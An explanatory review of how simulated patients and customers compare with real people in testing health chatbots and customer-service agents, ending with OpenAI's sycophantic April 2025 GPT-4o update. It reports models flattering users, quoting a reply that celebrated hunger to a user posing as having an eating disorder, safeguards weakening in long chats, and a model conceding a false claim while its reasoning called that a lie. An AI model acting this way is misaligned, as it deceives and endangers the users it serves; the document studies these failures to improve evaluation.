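The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the loss in naming conditions and none of the loss in choosing a course of action. One likely reason is that GPT-4o still has its medical knowledge when told to act without it, so it can recognise the right suggestion in a reply. Real people lost the most at that step.

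Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action in either all ten runs or none. Repeatability is useful in a crash dummy because engineers have curves that convert its readings into injury risk, but nobody has such a curve for simulated patients. Developers take the failure rate directly from the simulated results, so ten near-identical patients give them little more information than one.

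To test whether simulated patients could predict which scenarios people would find hard, the researchers fitted a line through the ten scenarios for each model. A slope of 1 would mean people did 10 points better wherever simulated patients did 10 points better. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With only ten scenarios per line, the margins of error range from 0.25 to 0.51, and only GPT-4o's 0.33 is clearly above zero.

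The slopes for the course of action are slightly more encouraging than they look. Simulated patients nearly always scored 0% or 100%, so a slope of 1 would have required people's accuracy to vary just as widely between scenarios. A slope of 0.33 still means that people were about 33 points more accurate in scenarios where simulated patients always succeeded than in those where they always failed. For GPT-4o, simulated patients' results therefore helped somewhat to predict which decisions people would find difficult, but not which conditions they would fail to name.

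Bean and colleagues registered the design of the human trial in advance but added the tests without human participants afterwards. They also used only one model to simulate patients, with one set of instructions adapted from earlier research. Their results are strong evidence against simulated patients of that kind, but more carefully designed ones might do better.

### Simulated patients modelled on real users

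Developers have since made simulated patients less cooperative. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated users that generate training conversations for a medical model. Each user's first message gives a minimal, partial or full account of the problem, and 10,965 real health conversations informed the probability of each. This imitates the incomplete first messages in the Oxford transcripts, but not people's trouble choosing among a chatbot's suggestions, because each conversation stops before the final reply.

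*PersonaChatBench* (2026) addresses the lack of variety among simulated patients by changing their trust, patience, concern for privacy and willingness to volunteer information while keeping the medical facts of a case fixed. A tester can then find out whether a chatbot does worse when the patient is impatient, for example. To estimate how often the chatbot would fail with the public, the tester would also need to know how common each type of patient is.

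Checks on simulated patients can miss the most important question, which is whether they behave like real ones. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online medical consultations, checked whether its simulated patients stated the facts of the case accurately and raised everything on a set agenda. The paper acknowledges that these checks do not establish realistic behavior. A patient who never forgets a symptom would do very well on them, while many of the people in the Oxford transcripts would do badly.

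*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated and real users on medical and other topics. The simulated users were easier to satisfy and gave much more positive feedback, so tests that rely on them may overestimate chatbots. A simulator trained on real users' messages generally came closer to real behaviour. Researchers have similarly compared real customers with the simulated ones used to test customer-service agents.

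Simulated patients can still help developers find faults before release. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India that advise people how urgently they need care. The testers based their simulated users on real conversations, and local teams checked these simulated users. The testers report that this reduced the number of failures that reached real users. But they warn that real conversations are longer and more varied and that real users differ in language and literacy, so developers still need to monitor the chatbots after release.

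### Newer models and real symptoms

The three models in the Oxford trial are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge, but the old ones already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, so more knowledge alone could not have helped much with that task. Newer models could help more by asking better questions and explaining which of several possible conditions is most urgent, but exam questions don't measure either skill.

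The trial also relied on a proxy, since its participants were pretending to be patients, as StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out. People in real pain can feel where it hurts, so they might describe it better than someone working from a description. But frightened people might describe it worse, or ignore advice to wait. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, avoided this problem by asking people about their own symptoms. It ran a symptom checker built on Gemini in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026, and randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States to one of five versions. One version, a lightly instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions.

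About 9% of the participants (1,228) reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and clinicians assessed the system's answers for 517 of them. The versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn to ask included the reported diagnosis among their top five suggestions in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the versions that chose their own questions, but the difference was not significant. On average, the four versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead.

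The study is good evidence that a chatbot can recover some of the information users leave out. Those omissions caused the earlier and smaller of the two losses in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues measured whether the right diagnosis appeared in the AI's list, but not whether the user picked it out or went to the right place for care, so the study provides little evidence about the larger loss. They also couldn't check the advice given to people who never saw a doctor, some of whom may have needed one.

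The system's suggestions were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. Those clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a doctor in a consultation. Google, which employs the researchers, makes Gemini and Fitbit and would benefit from a successful symptom checker. The clinicians who judged the suggestions didn't know which came from the AI, so bias at that stage is less likely.

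One of the Oxford researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. But nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with the leading models of late 2026. A 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that studies of whether people would follow a chatbot's advice relied mostly on participants' stated intentions rather than their actions. So it remains unclear whether people make better decisions with current chatbots than without them.

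### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

Developers can avoid simulated users by examining real conversations after release. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, after testing it on four published test sets. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company supported the research of a fifth.

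On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, 6.2% of the chatbot Ash's responses were harmful, compared with 17% to 52% for six general-purpose models. All the models scored close to 100% on two other test sets, so those sets could no longer distinguish between them.

The remaining test set measured how often models directly answered 30 questions about suicide. Ash did so in 11% of cases and the other models in 19% to 68%. These rates are hard to interpret because some questions are dangerous to answer and others are dangerous to avoid. When asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time and GPT-5 93%. The researchers accept that directness is not in itself a measure of safety.

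For the audit, they sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Ash has two safeguards: the chat model can recommend a crisis line, and a separate classifier displays crisis resources if it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. The researchers had a language model read each conversation four times and flag any sign of such a risk. Where it flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, psychologists reviewed it:

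| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that had to flag a conversation | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user's wording was ambiguous. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no crisis line. In the third, it calmed the user but gave no resources, though it had given some a week earlier and did so again three days later.

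Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations to get a rate of 0.38%. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations, so the system could not have failed in them. The study's stated measure was the share of confirmed cases in which the user got no crisis resources, which is 3.75% of the 80 cases the psychologists confirmed. If every conversation the classifier caught was also a real case, there were 536 cases and the rate is 0.56%. Nobody reviewed the conversations the classifier caught, so the true rate for flagged conversations could be anywhere from 0.56% to 3.75%.

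The audit could also have missed cases that neither the classifier nor the language model flagged. To check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them. They found signs of risk in six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved any risk, so a 0.5% failure rate could mean that Ash fails in half of the conversations that involve risk. Six successes out of six are encouraging but too few to rule that out.

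The audit revealed behaviour that few test writers would think of. One user invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and how imminent it was. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chat model decoded them and gave crisis resources. Three of the four test sets also used only one or two messages at a time, too few to detect safeguards weakening over a long conversation.

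The paper doesn't show how far the test sets misjudged Ash. The test sets covered the chat model without the classifier and mostly checked for harmful or overly direct answers, while the audit covered the complete product and checked whether users got crisis resources. Measuring the gap would require scoring the same system by the same rule in both settings. The audit included only users who had agreed to share their data, and the other six models were not audited.

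### The same answer for different users

A test with realistic questions can still misjudge the risk if the grader has no information about the person asking. Advice to cut calories may suit a healthy adult but harm someone recovering from an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied how much this missing information affects safety scores. They work at Saarland University and Durham University and, unlike the researchers behind Ash and SymptomAI, were not assessing their own employer's product. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, a German research funder, supported two of them.

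One study used Reddit posts to write 48 questions about health and money that almost anyone could ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then graded each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once with access to the user's profile and once without.

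Answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a user profile, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable user. For users of medium vulnerability, scores for health advice fell to about 4, while those for financial advice hardly changed. For users with low vulnerability, scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

A grader without the user's profile judges answers as if they were for a typical user, much as NHTSA's chest injury curve estimates risk for a 35-year-old. But nobody has specified who the typical user is.

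In practice, users often mention some of their circumstances, which could help the chatbot give safer answers. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, which was still a point below the score given by a grader without the user's profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention. The two lists were similar, especially for health.

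That similarity may give too favorable a picture of real users, because the researchers asked people to rank facts from a list, which is easier than remembering to mention them. In the Oxford trial, more than half of the sampled first messages left out relevant symptoms, even though participants had a written scenario. Real users might therefore give a chatbot less useful information than the ranking experiment suggests, and benefit less from what they do disclose.

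The study's main weakness is its grader, o3, whose scores the researchers did not check against those of human experts. o3 may mark an answer down simply because a profile mentions debt or illness. The researchers point out that the pattern was the same for all three models in both health and finance, but o3 graded every answer, so a bias in its grading would also have produced a consistent pattern. Doctors and financial advisers would need to grade a sample of the same answers, with and without the profiles, to tell whether the two-point drop reflects real danger.

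## Customer-service agents tested with simulated customers

A health chatbot only gives advice, but a customer-service agent can also cancel an order, exchange a thermostat or move someone to another flight. Testers can therefore check what the agent did as well as what it wrote, but the customer in these tests is still usually a language model. In early 2026, two research groups replaced the simulated customer with people in a widely used test, and the agents' success rates changed.

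### A retail task in τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent doesn't see these instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants by asking. It has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders.

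After the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The program gives only a pass or a fail, so an agent that orders the wrong switches fails even if it handles the thermostat perfectly. Yao and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all four attempts only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

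Each attempt at a task needs a person or a program to play the customer. Eight attempts at all 165 tasks take 1,320 conversations, and a developer may want to repeat them after each change to the agent. People are too slow and expensive for that, and they behave differently from one another. Some developers also use simulated customers to train agents, as in *MUA-RL* (2025), so a flaw in the simulator can affect the agent itself as well as its test score.

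### The same agent with different customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

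The rates for the two Claude models differ by almost 9 points, more than the variation between runs would easily explain. A developer who tested two versions of an agent with different simulators could mistake such a difference for progress. Sonnet 4.5 may have played the customer better, or it may have seen the tasks in its training data, and the researchers couldn't separate these two explanations.

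The problem persists with newer models. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulators on 375 tasks from τ-bench's successors. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. About half of that spread comes from one simulator, GPT-5.4-mini; the other six gave rates of 72.0% to 79.6%. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator, so part of the spread could be chance.

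Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each group, 18 in all, and each participant attempted four of them with the same GPT-4o agent.

### Calibration error

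The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50.0% of those with simulated customers on the same tasks. The averages look fairly close, but they hide larger differences at particular levels of difficulty. The calibration error measures these:

Calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |human success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ|

Here i is a level of difficulty and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The error is zero if the success rate is the same with people and simulated customers at every level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 points.

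On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. If the six levels have about the same weight, these two contribute (30.8 + 21.0) / 6 = 8.6 of the 15.1 points of calibration error. The simulated rate was too low at one level and too high at the other, so the two differences partly cancel in the overall average but not in the calibration error, which ignores their direction.

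Part of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers sorted them. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks probably reached the hardest level by bad luck. The success rate with human customers also can't fall below 0%, so any success with them at that level counts as an underestimate by the simulator. The 21-point gap at the 60% level is better evidence against the simulator, because luck could have either raised or lowered the simulated success rate there.

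### Dialect, age and country

The US participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Each age group below has about 40 people per dialect, except the 55-and-over group, which has only 22 AAVE speakers.

| Age | Standard American English: agent's success rate | Standard American English: calibration error | AAVE: agent's success rate | AAVE: calibration error |
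|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The agent did 11 points worse with AAVE speakers, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 8 points among the youngest participants and 19 among the oldest, but the second figure is uncertain because the study had few older AAVE speakers. Because dialect and race went together in the US sample, the study can't show whether the gap was due to dialect, race or something else associated with them.

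The average success rate with simulated customers, 50.0%, is almost the same as the rate with speakers of Standard American English, but a shop that relied on the simulation would have overestimated the rate for AAVE speakers by more than 10 points. Even for Standard American English speakers, the calibration error was 11.7, so the simulation still mispredicted which tasks would fail.

Outside the United States, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants (with a calibration error of 18.9 points), 43.5% with Kenyans (15.6 points) and 43.7% with Nigerians (17.6 points). The differences in success between countries were not significant and were smaller than those between dialects.

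Giving the simulator a nationality in its prompt didn't reliably reduce calibration error. An Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

### Who causes the failures

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched on difficulty, and judged who was responsible:

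| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

A developer working from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's own mistakes. But when people played the customer, most failures began with a customer who was ambiguous, misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required. A better agent could prevent some of these, for example by repeating the order back before changing it. Others would never happen in a real shop, because they come from participants misreading the instructions or forgetting the second item, and real customers usually know what they came for. The success rate with real customers could therefore be higher than 45.2%.

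### The User-Sim Index

For a larger comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was GPT-5.2. They also had 31 language models play the same customers, and scored each model on a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100.

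The index is the average of six scores. Four compare behaviour, which the researchers measured mostly by searching messages for certain words and patterns. The score for each behaviour is twice the smaller of the human and simulated figures, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error. The sixth compares survey answers about the agent, such as how efficient it was and whether the customer would use it again.

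DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index. The last column compares people with other people, which gives a realistic ceiling:

| Part of the index | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, repetition | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
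| Reaction to errors | Frustration, blame, changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcome | 100 minus the calibration error | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Agreement on the survey | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the calculation is (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

Style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. It has the same weight as the outcome, though some of what it covers, such as how often a customer uses dashes, probably makes little difference to an agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its calibration error of 8.1 was as low as the error between groups of people. A developer who only wanted to predict success rates might do better with it than with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose error was 11.9.

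More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers, so developers can't assume that their next model will be more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The index tended to rise with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

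### Customers who cooperate too readily

The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models simulating customers than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

In the researchers' transcripts, a person returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", couldn't say which order it was in and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in polite full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation. The person kept repeating that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and then asked for three bags on a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, but it also appears in message lengths, with 29.0% of people's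 messages having three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues partly blame the inflated success rates on simulators that give all their information at once. Jain and Sandhu's results cast some doubt on that. Their simulators' most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbade. But the agent's success rate was about 4 points lower, on average, when this happened, and more than 50 points lower when the simulator abandoned its goal. These comparisons between conversations weren't controlled, so simulators may have volunteered more in harder tasks.

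Early disclosure also lets an agent pass without having to gather the facts. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer volunteered information, but the database ended up the same, so τ-bench still passed the agent. Overall, the simulator broke its instructions in some way in 24.4% of the successful conversations. One language model both wrote the criteria for these breaches and applied them, so the exact share is uncertain.

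A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic, either. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), simulators trained on real conversations expose weaknesses that cooperative ones hide. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, the success rate with each of the four models trained to imitate people was lower than with real people. The researchers attribute this mainly to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

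### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look harder than they are, while Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers inflate success overall. These findings are mostly compatible, because the overall success rate in the first study was also about 5 points higher with simulated customers than with US participants. That study also used a larger share of hard tasks than usual, since GPT-4o succeeded on 50.0% of the 18 tasks chosen but 67.8% of all retail tasks. With the usual mix, underestimates on the hardest tasks would offset less of the overestimates on the others.

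Zhou and colleagues also sorted tasks differently, basing difficulty on the average result across all the simulators, so the success rate with an individual simulator could be too high or too low at any level. They kept only conversations in which, according to GPT-5, the participant had played the role well and answered the survey carefully. This filter probably removed some of the customer mistakes that Seshadri and colleagues blamed for most failures, and so raised the success rate with human customers. Without it, the simulators' success rates might have looked even more inflated.

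Neither study's success rates measure satisfaction. Of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, people in Zhou and colleagues' survey judged 70.6% successful. They also judged about a third of the conversations it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. People can misjudge a conversation because they don't see the database, and an agent may say it has made an exchange when it hasn't. τ-bench can also wrongly fail an agent that solves the problem in an unexpected but acceptable way.

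### Customers who can walk away

The participants in both studies were also proxies, like the volunteers who played patients in the Oxford trial, because somebody else had given them their goals, and a person told to buy something doesn't decide against it the way a real customer might.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who had their own money at stake. Payment followed in 793 of them. Chen cut off a sample of the conversations at up to three points each and had a language model write the customer's next message at each point. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

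Simulated messages were 0.40 steps closer to a purchase than real ones for customers who didn't end up paying, but only 0.09 steps closer for those who did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the average error shrank, but largely because the simulated versions of eventual buyers became too reluctant.

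The effect is moderate and was observed in a single service. It matters more when testing a sales agent than an agent that handles keyboard exchanges, because pressure that drives real people away could seem to work on simulated customers. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers.

### The case for simulators

Simulated conversations are cheap. Jain and Sandhu's seven simulators cost between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation. They calculate that 64,000 training conversations would cost about $1,100 with one of the better simulators. People would need about 10,000 hours for the same number at the pace Seshadri and colleagues expected of their participants, which was four tasks in 35 to 40 minutes.

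Simulators are also easier to hold constant, so a developer can test two agents with the same simulator model, prompt and tasks. If a simulator raises every agent's success rate by 10 points, it still ranks the agents correctly, much as a dummy with too stiff a chest can still show which seat belt is gentler. Neither τ-bench study tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each had people talk to only one agent. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which simulators and people ranked AI assistants very similarly, but only for maths tutoring and document writing.

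Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer knows not to trust the simulated ranking. This seems sensible, though a small human sample could easily miss a problem that affects one group of customers.

### Attempts to build and measure better simulators

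Instructing a simulated customer to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. Over 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

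Hathidara and colleagues at the software company SAP built MirrorBench to measure how human a simulated user sounds, regardless of whether the task succeeds. It compares simulators with 795 real conversations. It scores variety of vocabulary by subtracting the human average from the simulator's score and dividing by the standard deviation among people. The result is similar to a crash dummy's BioRank score, but it can be positive or negative, so a developer can see whether a simulator's vocabulary is too varied or too repetitive.

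MirrorBench uses a language model to judge tone and behaviour, and the scores depend heavily on which model is used. On one measure, the same GPT-4o simulator scored from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge. Claude 4 Sonnet was one of the two most human-like simulators when it was also the judge, but it was in the bottom third on the User-Sim Index. The judge may favour its own style, although its scores correlated moderately well with human ratings. The two benchmarks also use different conversations and measure different things, so neither ranking shows which simulator is best for a particular test.

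In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026), Wang and Hu tried to reproduce an earlier experiment on trust in AI, with LLMs in place of people. The 50 original participants had seen only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Mistral Small, the LLM that came closest, missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, for example, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, while Mistral Small did so 43.2% of the time.

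A simulator could still be useful if it showed in which subjects people trust AI more. But Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the experiment with people would give an error of about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would give 4.6. They tested only fairly small open models, so the leading models might do better. They also had to guess which questions had gone with which wording, because the original researchers hadn't released that information.

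Measures of realism can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the User-Sim Index, deliberately gave simulators ten faults, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. They then checked whether measures adapted from four earlier projects scored the faulty simulators lower. The best set detected six faults, and the set adapted from the User-Sim study detected none. All four sets missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking.

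The group's own measures detected all ten faults, though this is less impressive because the same researchers chose them. They also compared six working simulators using 351 real sessions in which people and AI agents built things such as apps and games. The simulator that behaved most like the original users did not produce the ranking of agents closest to the reference ranking.

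## The GPT-4o update that passed its checks in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on prepared tests and a small number of users. Both sets of results looked good, so the company released the update to everyone. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this was bad for them. None of the release tests had measured sycophancy.

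### From training to rollback

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it without the training data and reward signals.

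Before release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff who talked to the model at length | Some said it "felt" slightly off; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
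| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because the experts were uneasy, but decided to trust the users' reactions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

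OpenAI admits that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Such examples show that the behaviour occurred but not how common it was, because people share them for being striking. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a rate of sycophancy for the withdrawn version, so the size of the gap between its test results and its behaviour in use is unknown.

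### A dummy with no sensor in the ankle

A crash dummy with no sensors below the knee gives the same readings whether or not the crash would have broken the driver's ankles. OpenAI's tests also lacked a measurement they needed, and more test questions or a larger A/B test would not have supplied it. The safety evaluations helped little because they mostly dealt with users trying to cause harm, but here the user was the person at risk.

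OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Even the existing tests for made-up facts and deception served mainly to track progress, and poor results did not directly block a release.

The comparison with a crash-test dummy is imperfect in that some expert testers did notice a problem. Their unease was more like a sensor reading with no injury criterion, because OpenAI had no rule for how much unease should stop a release. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the testers' vague but correct warning.

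### Approval as a proxy for benefit

The A/B test used real people with their own questions, so it avoided the main weakness of simulated patients and customers. But OpenAI measured whether people liked the model and used that as a proxy for whether it was good for them. Sycophancy can make people like a model more while making it worse for them. Someone told that a bad business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up and lose money months later.

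The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training, because thumbs ratings supplied the new reward signal and were also among the test's measures. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in a test too, even if its advice has become worse. OpenAI said in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

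Usage is also a doubtful measure of benefit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations submitted by users and found that those in which the chatbot declared affection or misrepresented its sentience or abilities were twice as long as others. Such claims may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may have given the chatbot more chances to make them. Either way, a developer who measures success by conversation length would count many of these conversations as successes.

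### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged a different gap between tests and use. OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but break its rules many messages later. The company published no failure rates.

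The post referred only to "recent heartbreaking cases". *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the post followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI's statement concerned ChatGPT's safeguards in general, not the April update.

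Researchers have since compared short and long conversations. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a user who never gives up a mistaken belief. The simulated user reads each reply and makes a new argument, for up to 25 turns. A conversation counts as a collapse when the tested model asserts the false claim or stereotype as true. In one such conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by their metal. At turn 12 it agreed that the lights weigh the cars, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie.

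| Model | False claims: collapsed by turn 5 | False claims: by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | Stereotypes: by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

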